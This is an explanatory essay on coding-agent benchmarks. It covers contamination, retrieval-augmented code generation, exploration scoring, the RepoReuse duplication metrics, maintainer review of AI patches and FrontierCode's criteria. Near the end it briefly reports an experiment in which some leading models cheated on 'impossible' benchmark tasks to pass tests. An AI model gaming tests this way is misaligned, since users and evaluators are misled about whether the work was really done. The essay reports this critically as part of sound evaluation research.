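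Results on ExpertCrowd-SWE suggest that this may already have affected DeepSWE scores. Engineers from Toptal, a freelancing company, wrote ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks, most of them on versions of projects from August or September 2026. The four models that were almost level on DeepSWE had widely spread scores here: 67.3% for Opus 5.5, 63.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 40.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and somewhere between 32% and 34% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

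We would expect a pattern like this if Gemini and DeepSeek had trained on DeepSWE's tasks or on many similar ones, but there are other possible explanations. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected their tasks because they were hard for leading models, which tends to spread the scores out. They also give partial credit and let each model use its own company's tools. The comparison is a good reason to look for contamination in DeepSWE, but it doesn't show that there is any.

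Private tasks are less likely to end up in training data. They also let agents keep the tools they would have in real work, which is why Jain prefers private benchmarks such as CursorBench. An agent can read documentation or search for an error message without coming across the answer. Benchmarks in which agents rebuild public programs have to block network access, so agents can't do these searches.

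But outsiders can't inspect private tasks. OpenAI and Datacurve could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. If a CursorBench test required a particular function name, only Cursor could find the fault, and Cursor also sells a model that it evaluates on CursorBench. Private tasks also don't stay entirely private, because testing a model that runs on a company's servers requires sending the tasks there.

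Cognition, the coding company that created FrontierCode, compromises by letting Artificial Analysis run the private tasks, so at least the scores don't come from the benchmark's owner. Vrdoljak and colleagues instead published 24 of their tasks and kept 76 private. Outsiders can judge the quality of the 24, and if later models improve much more on those than on the other 76, contamination would be a likely reason. With only 24 public tasks, though, a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance.

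### How new a problem must be

A problem can be newer than a model's training data and still closely resemble problems in it. Jain and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a problem that asks how many numbers in a list belong to the most frequent values. For `[1, 3, 3, 4, 4]` the answer is 4, because 3 and 4 each appear twice. Any model has seen thousands of programs that count things, so it can solve this problem without having seen it before.

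Practice on one kind of problem can also make a model seem more broadly skilled than it is. A small DeepSeek model in the same study solved 60% of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, but only 26% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Jain and colleagues suspect that such models had become too specialized in HumanEval's short exercises. New exercises in the same style might not have revealed that specialization.

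Vrdoljak and colleagues checked their tasks for overlap with 93 public benchmark datasets. This should catch a reworded copy of an old task, but it is much less likely to catch a feature that already exists in another project under another name. It would be hard to find a useful programming task with no similar feature in another project.

*BenchEvolver* (2026) makes harder variants of old problems. Leading models had saturated 57 of the 80 hard LiveCodeBench problems it examined. It combined 64 new variants with 27 difficult originals, and on this set GPT-5.5 scored 62.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 27.5%. So a model that solves a problem may well fail on a close variant. Such a failure doesn't show that the model had memorized the original, because the variants were meant to be harder and the project kept only those that models often failed.

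How new a problem needs to be depends on what the score is meant to measure. A company that wants to know whether an agent can add features to its software needs tasks that have no finished solution. The ABS task is new enough for that, although it adapts a known idea, as most paid programming does. The agent can borrow the idea from Python, but Python's code would not work in ABS. The agent has to find where ABS reads the two existing numbers, pass a third number, the step, through the rest of the program, and decide what should happen when the step is zero.

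A claim that a model can invent new methods needs much stronger evidence, because a standard method may solve a problem even if the problem is recent and its solution is unpublished. The evaluator would have to show that the known methods fail.

For the many tasks in between, evaluators could measure how much work is left after someone finds the closest existing code. They could give that code to a weaker model that fails the task without it. If the weaker model passes with it, the hard part was probably finding or remembering the right code. If it still fails, a stronger model that passes probably did more than make simple changes to that code.

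## CodeRAG-Bench: finding human-written code and building on it

In 2024, Wang and colleagues ran a large version of this experiment, called CodeRAG-Bench. It gives a model existing code and documentation with each task, then compares the model's pass rates with and without that material. An agent that looked up outside code on SWE-bench Pro could be breaking the rules, but CodeRAG-Bench is designed to test how much such lookups help. It also scores the search, so it comes close to judging models on the code they find.

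### From a question to tested code

The "RAG" in the name stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. Suppose the task is to write `duration_seconds`, the function that converts text such as "1h30m" into seconds. The process has five steps:

1. The search system takes the description of the task as its query.
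2. It ranks the stored documents by how well they match. A keyword method such as BM25 looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, so it may match "convert to seconds" with a function described as "parse a timeout".
3. A program places the top documents, normally five, in front of the task.
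4. The model reads all of this and writes its code.
5. The evaluator runs the tests.

The model gets one set of documents and can't search again if they turn out to be useless. A coding agent can keep searching.

Wang and colleagues took their tasks from existing Python benchmarks. For most tasks, they also identified the ideal documents, so they could measure how much a perfect search would help.

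| Kind of task | Problem sets | Ideal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Short exercises | HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench | The problem's own solution (none for LiveCodeBench) |
| Using libraries | DS-1000, ODEX | Documentation for the library functions in the solution |
| Working in a project | RepoEval, SWE-bench Lite | Code from the project, such as the files the reference solution changes |
| Search only | CodeSearchNet | The function that fits the description |

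The search systems could search five sources: 1,100 solutions to exercises, 79,400 online tutorials, 34,000 pages of library documentation, 23.5 million posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and 1.7 million files from GitHub. Wang and colleagues compared ten search systems and ten models, then combined some of the best.

### Where the extra material helped

The table compares pass rates when models are given no added material, search results or the ideal documents. The ranges cover five search setups. StarCoder2 is a small open model, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are older OpenAI models.

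| Tasks | Model | Nothing added | Search results | Ideal documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | StarCoder2 | 31.7% | 34.8–43.9% | 94.5% |
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.0–75.0% | 91.5% |
| DS-1000 | StarCoder2 | 29.2% | 33.4–36.7% | 30.0% |
| DS-1000 | GPT-3.5 | 43.7% | 36.7–37.4% | 42.9% |
| RepoEval | StarCoder2 | 26.5% | 36.7–53.9% | 42.0% |
| RepoEval | GPT-3.5 | 23.9% | 30.8–49.6% | 39.1% |
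| SWE-bench Lite | GPT-4o | 2.3% | 6.7–21.7% | 30.7% |

Search helped most on tasks inside a project, as expected, since a model without tools can hardly repair a file it has never seen. In SWE-bench Lite, search finds the code that needs fixing, while in HumanEval it finds a solution to copy or adapt. These are quite different skills, and a benchmark that rewards "finding existing code" could be testing either.

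When models worked on a project, code from outside it helped much less than code from within it. On RepoEval, GPT-4o's score rose from 32.4% to 62.2% with code from the same project, but only to 35.4% with the best outside source.

GPT-3.5 did worse on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, when it received search results. Wang and colleagues suspected that strong models had already learned the common libraries, so they also tested a subset of ODEX that uses the 20 rarest libraries. GPT-3.5's pass rate on this subset rose from 17.2% to 20.7% with documentation from one search system and to 24.1% with another. It stayed the same in two other setups and fell to 13.8% in a fifth. Every pass rate published for the subset is a multiple of 1/29, so the subset probably contains 29 problems, and each change amounts to only one or two of them.

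Irrelevant documents can lead a model to write wrong code. In one ODEX problem, the model had to find the values that two pandas series share. The search returned documentation for `join_segmentations`, a function from an image-processing library, and the model called that function. Adding more documents didn't solve this. In most setups, pass rates were highest with about five documents, and lower-ranked ones mainly added noise.

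### What to do with the stored answers

For HumanEval and MBPP, the collection of exercise solutions contains the answer to every problem in the test. Wang and colleagues removed these answers when they tested the search systems with the models, so the "search results" column for HumanEval shows how much other people's solutions to different problems help. GPT-3.5 gained 2.4 points at best. The "ideal documents" column shows how the models perform when given the answer.

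In a later experiment, CodeRAG-Bench let the systems search all five sources and seems to have left the answers in them. StarCoder2's pass rate on HumanEval rose from 31.7% to 97.6% when BM25 searched the stored solutions. This shows that BM25 is good at finding the solutions, but it provides almost no evidence that StarCoder2 can program.

Removing the official answers doesn't remove every copy, either. Wang and colleagues found that many of the tutorials and Stack Overflow posts covered the same problem as the HumanEval task and could reveal the answer. An evaluator who wants to measure adaptation would have to search the whole collection for near-copies, which is hard with 25 million documents.

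Much of GPT-4o's apparent gain from library documentation on HumanEval may not come from the documents. Its score rose from 75.6% to 90.9% with them, but they shouldn't help much on exercises that rarely need a library. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports 88.4% for GPT-4o on the same exercises with nothing added, so the 75.6% was probably low for some reason other than missing documentation, such as the wording of the prompt.

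### How to score a search

Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search found, and precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant. Neither depends on the order of the results. CodeRAG-Bench's main search measure, nDCG@10, does. It looks at the first ten results and gives less credit to relevant documents further down the list. If relᵢ is 1 when the document at rank i is relevant and 0 when it isn't, then

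DCG = sum of relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / the highest DCG that any ordering could achieve

Suppose three functions in a project would help a model write `duration_seconds`. The search returns five functions, and the second and fifth are relevant. Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 2/5, or 40%. The rank-weighted score works out as follows:

DCG = 1/log₂ 3 + 1/log₂ 6 ≈ 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02

highest DCG = 1/log₂ 2 + 1/log₂ 3 + 1/log₂ 4 ≈ 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13

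nDCG ≈ 1.02 / 2.13 ≈ 0.48

If the same two functions came first and second, nDCG would rise to about 0.77, while recall would stay at 67%.

BM25 scored a perfect 100 on HumanEval (nDCG multiplied by 100), but the search was easy because each stored solution begins with the text of its problem, which is also the query. On DS-1000, where the system had to work out which library functions a problem needed, BM25 scored 5.2 and the best system scored 33.1.

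A high search score doesn't guarantee working code. The clearest example is MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. GPT-4o passed 81.4% of the problems when its input included the answer to each one, barely more than the 79.4% it passed without them. Another model, DeepSeekCoder-33B, passed 92.2% with the answers, so the answers weren't at fault.

Search methods with nearly the same search score can also lead to very different solve rates. On SWE-bench Lite, BM25 scored 43.0 and OpenAI's embedding model 43.3, yet GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the tasks with BM25's results and 21.0% with OpenAI's. Voyage scored only 29.1, but GPT-4o solved 15.7% with its results. One possible reason is that the score covers ten results, while the model normally sees five. The score also doesn't measure how misleading the irrelevant results are.

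Working code also doesn't show that the search was good. StarCoder2 did best on DS-1000 with results from BM25, which was the worst of the ten systems at searching for those problems. It did better with those results than with the ideal documentation, perhaps because the extra text gave it useful examples of how to write an answer. A model may also solve the problem without using the documents, from what it learned in training. An evaluator can credit the search only after comparing the result with a run that had no documents, and preferably also with one that had irrelevant documents.

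### SWE-Explore: scoring where an agent looks

Two benchmarks from 2026 score how well an agent explores a project separately from how well it repairs the code.

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 848 issues from 203 projects in ten programming languages. The system under test gets an issue and the project, and returns up to five regions of code, each a file name and a range of lines, but it doesn't have to fix the issue.

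To decide which lines count as relevant, Zhang and colleagues collected at least two successful repairs of each issue by strong models and recorded what those models read. The core was the lines the models read in every successful run. A language model then proposed a few additions, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The core averages 1,578 lines per issue, in projects that average 180,000 lines.

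They also tested whether better search leads to more repairs. For 150 issues, they hid all the code except the regions a search system had returned, then had the same repair agent try to fix the bug. The table gives the rank-weighted score (nDCG over the first 500 lines returned), the recall of core lines, and the share of issues repaired.

| Source of the regions | nDCG | Line recall | Issues repaired |
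|---|---|---|---|
| The core lines themselves | 0.858 | 95% | 59.7% |
| CoSIL | 0.824 | 79% | 59.3% |
| Codex | 0.901 | 19% | 50.3% |
| Claude Code | 0.938 | 15% | 48.0% |
| OrcaLoca | 0.311 | 3% | 45.3% |
| AweAgent | 0.954 | 14% | 41.3% |
| BM25 | 0.132 | 2% | 12.7% |
| Random regions | 0.004 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

Agents that search step by step clearly beat a single keyword search. Beyond that, the search scores are a poor guide to which agent will lead to more repairs. AweAgent had the highest rank-weighted score, even higher than the core lines themselves, but the repair agent fixed slightly fewer issues with AweAgent's regions than with OrcaLoca's. The repair test used 150 issues, so a gap of four points could easily be chance. The search scores also seem to cover all 848 issues, and OrcaLoca may have done better on the 150 used for repair.

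Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between nDCG and the repair rate across all the systems. Most of that correlation comes from the large gap between the agents and the cruder methods. The published averages for the nine agents alone give a correlation of about 0.09. The researchers say that nDCG separates broad levels of quality better than it orders similar systems.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* reports that general coding agents cover only 14% to 19% of the lines that matter. This figure makes the agents sound worse than they are, because those lines, the core, contain what successful agents read, which is usually far more than a repair needs. In one issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a calculation overflowed because it multiplied two 32-bit integers. The core has 26 lines, with 21 around the faulty function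 and five in a test file. Codex returned 13 of them, including the line that needed changing, so its recall was 50%. Over the 150 issues, the repair agent fixed 50.3% with Codex's regions and 59.7% with the full core, although Codex typically missed about four fifths of the core lines.

CoSIL has much higher recall partly because it returns whole files, as it did for the scikit-learn bug, but whole files use many tokens. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) compares whole files with trimmed versions on 71 issues, supplying the right files in both cases. The model fixed about as many issues with the trimmed code, using 19,000 to 26,000 tokens of code per fix instead of 94,000 with whole files.

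Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the core the repair agent was given. On easier issues, the repair rate stayed low with up to half of the core regions, then rose sharply as the share increased from 50% to 75%. Once the agent had 75%, irrelevant code did little harm. But the agent did better on these issues with no code than with a quarter of the core. Zhang and colleagues suspect memorization, so a successful repair in this test does not prove that the search found anything useful.

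### ContextBench: code that agents find and then leave out

*ContextBench* (2026) has 1,136 tasks from 66 projects. For each task, a developer marked the relevant code by tracing the functions and classes that the reference solution depends on. GPT-5 then tried to solve the task from the marked code alone. If none of its attempts passed the tests, two more developers marked the code independently, and all three agreed on a final version.

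Another correct solution might need different code, but this seems to be a minor problem, at least for the 82 tasks that ContextBench checked. Each task had two different working patches, and the relevant code for the two overlapped by 95% on average.

The benchmark records every piece of code an agent opens while trying to solve a task. The table shows five agents, all using GPT-5, on a 500-task subset.

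| Agent | Line recall | Line precision | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

The agents with the most precise searches solved the fewest tasks, so ranking these agents by precision would get the order of their pass rates backward. Because the pass rates are close together, this result doesn't show that reading irrelevant code helps.

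Some agents find the right code but don't use it. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. By the benchmark's measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 failed to use about 43% of the code they found, compared with 18% for GPT-5 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures may be overstated, because an agent could have learned something from a function it left off its list.

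Better search still leads to more repairs, but the gain is limited. In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) gave three open models the names of the files that the reference solution changes in each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The average pass rate rose from 44.7% to 52.4%. The models could already search the projects themselves, so the 7.7-point gain is what the correct file names added to their own searches. Even with those names, 714 of the 1,500 attempts failed, so for these models, writing the repair was a bigger obstacle than finding the file.

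### Whether strong models still gain from supplied code

Wang and colleagues already saw signs in 2024 that stronger models gained less from retrieved documents. On ODEX, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 57.2% without documents and between 39.6% and 54.4% with them, depending on the source. Most of the models they examined tended to copy functions from the documents, and sometimes overwrote the function they were supposed to write.

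HumanEval scores are now too close to the maximum to be very informative. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.3% alone and 94.5% to 95.7% with retrieved code. With retrieval, it solved one to three fewer of the 164 problems, and it could have gained at most six. Five small open models improved from 49.0% to 55.0% on average when the search returned short blocks of code, but fell to 34.8% when BM25 searched unprocessed question-and-answer pairs.

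The same study suggests why almost-right code can be harmful. Text-processing exercises often depend on small details, such as whether a range includes its last element, and a model that copies a similar function may copy the wrong detail. Inserted code can also cause simpler errors. On MBPP, StarCoder2 made 18 indentation errors with retrieved blocks and none without them.

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, tested 13 open models on 599 problems that ask for well-known algorithms in seven programming languages. For each problem, they searched GitHub for an implementation in the right language. With the results as examples, the average pass rate barely changed, from 41.2% to 40.9%. The two best models improved, gpt-oss-20B from 88.0% to 90.2% and QwQ-32B from 69.6% to 74.6%, but StarCoder2-15B, one of the weakest, fell from 13.7% to 8.7%. So strong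 models may be better at using examples, even if they need them less.

On the 219 hardest problems, the average rose from 12.9% to 16.9%. Maveli and colleagues conclude that examples help when a model knows little about the algorithm. That is plausible, but they chose these problems because the models had done badly on them in the first run, so some results would probably have improved after any change to the prompt. They also found no suitable code for 168 of the 599 problems and used the original prompt for those, so the average effect across all the problems looks smaller than the effect on the rest.

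Agents can also build on solutions to earlier tasks. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) tests this with 376 tasks related to earlier ones. Agents had the highest pass rate when given a short summary of the right earlier task. When they searched the earlier work freely, they often gained little, and irrelevant material could make their results worse.

None of these studies tested today's leading models, so we don't know how much extra code would help them on public tasks. The case for supplying code is strongest when a model can't have seen that code in training. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tests models on private libraries and finds that retrieved examples of how to use a library consistently help. Training a model on the library worked even better, even when the comparison models were given the source code of the exact functions they needed.

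## RepoReuse: reuse of existing code counted as good work

CodeRAG-Bench and the other search benchmarks credit existing code only when it helps a model pass the tests. A strong model can often pass by writing everything from scratch. This doesn't lower its score, but it may harm the project by leaving it with two pieces of code that do the same job.

### What a duplicate costs

In the earlier example, one version of `duration_seconds` called the project's `read_timeout` and another used its own loop. Suppose the maintainers extend `read_timeout` to accept days, so that "2d" means 48 hours. The version that calls `read_timeout` now accepts "2d" too, but the version with its own loop raises an error until someone remembers it and makes the same change there.

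Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, point out that the copies can also diverge over time, and that everyone who works on the project later has more code to read. They worry most that agents write code much faster than people can check it.

Duplicating code is sometimes safer, though, because two functions that look alike today may have to change for different reasons. For example, the maintainers might decide that a timeout of "0s" should mean "no limit". That may be sensible for `read_timeout`, but it would break a function that only converts text into seconds. Anyone building a benchmark that rewards reuse therefore has to decide which existing functions a good solution should call.

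### A project that keeps the agent's own code

RepoReuse, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, has 75 chains of tasks set in five widely used Python libraries, including seaborn, which draws statistical charts. Each chain has about five turns, and in each turn the agent adds a new file with three functions. The files stay in the project, so by turn 5 the agent can build on about 12 of its own functions as well as the library's.

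Each turn starts a new session, so the agent doesn't remember writing the earlier code. The task lists the functions the agent wrote earlier, describes what they do and encourages the agent to reuse them. It never names the library functions that would help, so the agent has to find those itself. The researchers delete the project's history and also its tests, which often spell out conventions that the agent is supposed to learn from the code.

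To create each task, GPT-5.6 Sol started from an internal function in a library, followed the calls from one function to the next, and selected a few related functions. It then wrote the task and a reference solution that calls those functions. The hidden tests, about 11 per turn, check for the results that the reference solution produced when the researchers ran it. From turn 2 onward, each turn's targets are the functions its reference solution calls, on average 1.9 from the library and 2.4 from earlier turns.

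### Reuse rate, recall and duplicated chains

RepoReuse calculates two figures for each turn, separately for the library's functions and the agent's own:

reuse rate = targets that the new code calls / all targets

recall = targets that the agent read during the turn / all targets

A target counts as read if the agent opened at least one line of its code.

Suppose turn 3 of a chain asks for a function that adds up the hours in a work schedule and returns text such as "7h30m". The reference solution calls five existing functions, and the agent treats them as follows:

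| Target | Where it comes from | Read | Called |
|---|---|---|---|
| `load_schedule` | Library | Yes | Yes |
| `active_entries` | Library | Yes | No |
| `merge_overlaps` | Library | No | No |
| `duration_seconds` | Agent, turn 1 | Yes | Yes |
| `format_duration` | Agent, turn 2 | Yes | No |

For the library functions, recall is 2/3 (67%) and the reuse rate is 1/3 (33%). For the agent's own functions, recall is 100% and the reuse rate is 50%. The agent probably never found `merge_overlaps`, but it saw `active_entries` and `format_duration` and wrote its own code anyway, and all the tests may still pass.

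The third measure, the duplicated-chain rate, is the share of chains in which the agent has re-implemented at least one target so far. A target counts as re-implemented if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target calls, excluding Python's built-in functions. If `format_duration` calls five such functions and the new code calls four of them but not `format_duration` itself, the whole chain counts as duplicated from then on.

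This is a rough test. It skips any target that calls fewer than three such functions. The loop in `duration_seconds` calls only built-in functions, so an agent could copy it into every new file without affecting the rate. The test can also wrongly match two functions that call the same helpers but do different jobs.

### Five turns later

Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each with two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 turns. The table shows results averaged across these eight setups.

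| Measure | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own targets called | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Chains with duplicated logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

By turn 5, the agents read far less of the library but called its functions almost as often. In that turn, they called at least a quarter of the library targets without having read them first. The researchers suggest that the agents had seen the calls in their own earlier files. The agents may also have known the functions from training. RepoReuse takes its installation instructions from SWE-bench, so its libraries are probably among SWE-bench's twelve projects. Liang and colleagues found that models know those projects unusually well. The drop in reading is therefore not a problem in itself.

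The drop in calls to the agents' own functions is harder to excuse, because the agents read at least 98.9% of those functions in every setup. Ma and colleagues conclude that the agents were less inclined to build on existing code, but the design of the benchmark may explain part of the drop.

At turn 2, an agent has three functions of its own, and the reference solution uses most of them. By turn 5 it has about 12, and a sensible solution is more likely to use different functions than the reference does.

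Some of the earlier functions are also wrong. Six of the eight setups passed all the tests in fewer than half of their turns, and after a failure the chain continues with whatever code the agent left behind. The agent is instructed not to modify existing files, so if it notices a bug in an earlier function, it has to call the faulty code or write a new version. It also can't move existing shared code into a common helper, which is how a programmer would often avoid a duplicate. The published results don't separate calls to correct functions from calls to faulty ones.

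The increase in duplicated chains looks like a sign that the agents got worse, but the rate is cumulative and can never fall. If an agent had the same 13.8% chance of duplicating something in every turn, the share of duplicated chains after five turns would be

1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵ ≈ 52%

This is slightly more than the 50.8% the researchers found, so the agents may have duplicated code at a steady rate throughout. That is still a lot of duplication for five small tasks.

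Ma and colleagues also found that agents were far more likely to re-implement functions they didn't call than functions they called. This finding adds little, because the benchmark's definition excludes any function the agent called from counting as re-implemented.

### The same pass rate with twice the reuse

Ma and colleagues report that pass rates barely changed as the duplicates accumulated, though their tables give only averages over all turns. Another of their experiments shows more clearly that a pass rate can hide differences in reuse. They ran Qwen3.7-plus on three versions of the task that differed only in what the agent learned about its earlier work.

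| What the task included | Own targets called | Duplicated chains at turn 5 | Turns solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier work | 30.0% | 89.3% | 30.4% |
| A list of the earlier functions | 67.8% | 69.3% | 30.4% |
| The full code of the earlier files | 29.2% | 94.7% | 27.7% |

The list more than doubled reuse but made no difference to the share of turns solved. Surprisingly, giving the agent the full code did no better than giving it nothing. But the list came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse the listed functions, and the full code didn't, so the researchers can't say how much of the gain came from that sentence.

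Across models, those that reused more code also tended to do better on the tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called the most targets and solved the most turns (66% with one harness and 72% with the other), while Qwen3.7-plus solved the fewest and reused the least library code. This is partly because the tests' expected answers come from running the reference solution, so code that calls the same functions is more likely to give the same answer in unusual cases.

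In one seaborn chain, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a function in turn 4 that subtracts each group's average from the values in that group. The task in turn 5 was to summarize values adjusted this way, and it listed the earlier function. The agent read the function, then wrote the same steps again. Its new file passed all ten tests but had 262 lines, compared with 68 in the reference solution. Reusing the function would have required code to unpack its awkward output format, but that hardly justifies 194 extra lines.

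An earlier benchmark, SlopCodeBench, also has agents extend their own programs as the requirements change. According to *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, redundant code increased in 90% of its runs. Asking the agents to write clean code improved their first version, but the code then got worse at the same rate as it did without that instruction.

### One model's solution as the standard

All the targets in RepoReuse come from a single reference solution written by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the schedule example, an agent might add up the hours without needing `merge_overlaps`. That could be the simpler design, but it would still lower the reuse rate.

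The paper gives no scores for human programmers either. The best setup called 75.7% of the library targets. Ma and colleagues treat the rest as room for improvement, but a careful programmer who had never seen the reference solution might not reach 100%.

A fairer list of targets would include only functions that several good, independent solutions call. SWE-Explore similarly counts only the code that every successful run has read. ContextBench found that two working patches for the same task depended on nearly the same code. This suggests that one reference may often be enough for repairs, but a new feature leaves the programmer more freedom.

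Ma and colleagues mark the paper as work in progress and plan to add more libraries and models. They didn't test the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, which may duplicate less existing code. The most reliable result so far is the comparison of the three task versions, because any fault in the list of targets affects all three equally.

### Patches that maintainers would turn down

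An evaluator who asks maintainers whether they would accept the code doesn't need to choose a reference design. METR had four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches that five AI models wrote for SWE-bench Verified tasks, along with 47 of the original human patches. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had accepted all of them years before. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points lower. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment.

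The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could easily be between 55% and 81%. Even at 55%, the gap would be about 16 points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact adjustment.

The maintainers could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, or being poor quality, which included being wordy or ignoring the project's standards. They could reject an unnecessary duplicate on those quality grounds, but METR has no separate category for duplication, so its results don't show how often that happened.

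The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. None of the models could revise its patch after a review, as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems.

### FrontierCode and the maintainers' own criteria

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, turned this kind of review into a benchmark for new models. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote a list of criteria for each one. Tests check some of the criteria, and a language model judges others, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

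Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. For example, if calling an existing helper is a minor criterion worth 5% of the weight, an agent that writes its own version loses 5 points on that task, but it scores zero if that criterion is a blocker.

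One task shows how a blocker can penalize code that works perfectly. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Some warnings have more than one line, and the maintainer wants the whole message to go through the function:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n"
              << "Back up your files first.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly:

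```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n";
std::cerr << "Back up your files first.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. But if the maintainers later change `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version will split each warning between the file and the screen. Duplicate code creates the same problem, because maintainers have to make one change in two places. The agent had written `LOG_WARNING` itself, so the task doesn't test whether it can find a helper someone else wrote.

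Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. When it launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the best score since then, 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These are averages of weighted scores, so 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the patches.

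DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reused the most code in RepoReuse, scored 19.3% on FrontierCode, although it had nearly tied with Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE. FrontierCode's stricter criteria or contamination of DeepSWE's public tasks may explain the gap.

FrontierCode has two advantages over RepoReuse as a test of good design. First, each maintainer tries to write a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if that solution fails, the criteria are too rigid. Second, Cognition doesn't treat the project's own code as the ideal answer. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, often because reviewers had found an overlooked case. An agent that copied the accepted change could therefore lose points. The criteria still reflect personal judgment. Maintainers in METR's study turned down about a third of the human patches, which suggests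 that a problem one maintainer would reject a patch for may seem minor to another.

Cognition names "reusing existing abstractions" as something users expect from an agent without asking for it. So FrontierCode can reward reuse directly, but only in tasks where the maintainer wrote a criterion for it. Cognition hasn't published how many tasks include such a criterion.

The benchmark may also reward reuse indirectly. Some tasks limit how many lines a change may add, and an agent that writes 262 lines where 68 would do is more likely to exceed the limit. But Lu and colleagues also describe limits on which files an agent may touch, which could discourage it from moving duplicated code into a shared helper.

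## Whether looking up an existing solution is legitimate

RepoReuse and FrontierCode can reward an agent for using code that is already in the project. Some programmers would go further and also accept a finished solution from the web or from a later version of the same project. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who use a coding agent want working code.
2. Human programmers search for answers, copy code and call libraries as part of their job.
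3. Code that other people have tested and used is often safer than new code.
4. Therefore, an agent that finds a good existing solution has done the job.

The first premise is broadly true, but working code has to do more than pass the tests. CAISI describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in most cases. An agent that passes the tests for an impossible task can't have done what the user asked.

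The third premise has some support. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. A fix copied from the project itself, by contrast, has already been through review. But code that works in one program may be wrong for another, and a pasted copy doesn't get the corrections that maintainers later make to the original.

### How much code programmers copy

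The second premise has the most research behind it. In *DéjàVu*, Lopes and colleagues (2017) compared over 428 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, excluding forks (linked copies that GitHub users make of each other's projects). Only 85 million files were distinct, so about 80% repeated a file already in the collection. The share of copies was 40% in Java, 71% in Python, 73% in C++ and 94% in JavaScript.

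Very little of this copying involves a programmer finding a clever answer to a problem. The biggest cause in JavaScript is projects that store complete copies of the libraries they use, according to *DéjàVu* (2017), The Morning Paper's summary of the study. Only 6% of JavaScript projects do this with libraries from npm, the language's main package registry, but those projects account for almost 70% of the files. npm officially recommended the practice until 2015. Many other duplicates come from tools that create the same starting files for every new project. Lopes and colleagues examined 20 pairs of nearly identical files, and most were of this kind.

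So programmers rely on an enormous amount of other people's code, mostly as whole libraries and templates. The study is much weaker evidence about how often they copy a solution to the specific problem at hand.

Barr, Brun and colleagues (2014), in *The Plastic Surgery Hypothesis*, looked at individual changes instead. They took 15,723 changes that people had made to large Java projects and checked how much of each change already existed in the project just beforehand. They call this share graftability:

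graftability = lines of the change that already exist in the project / all lines of the change

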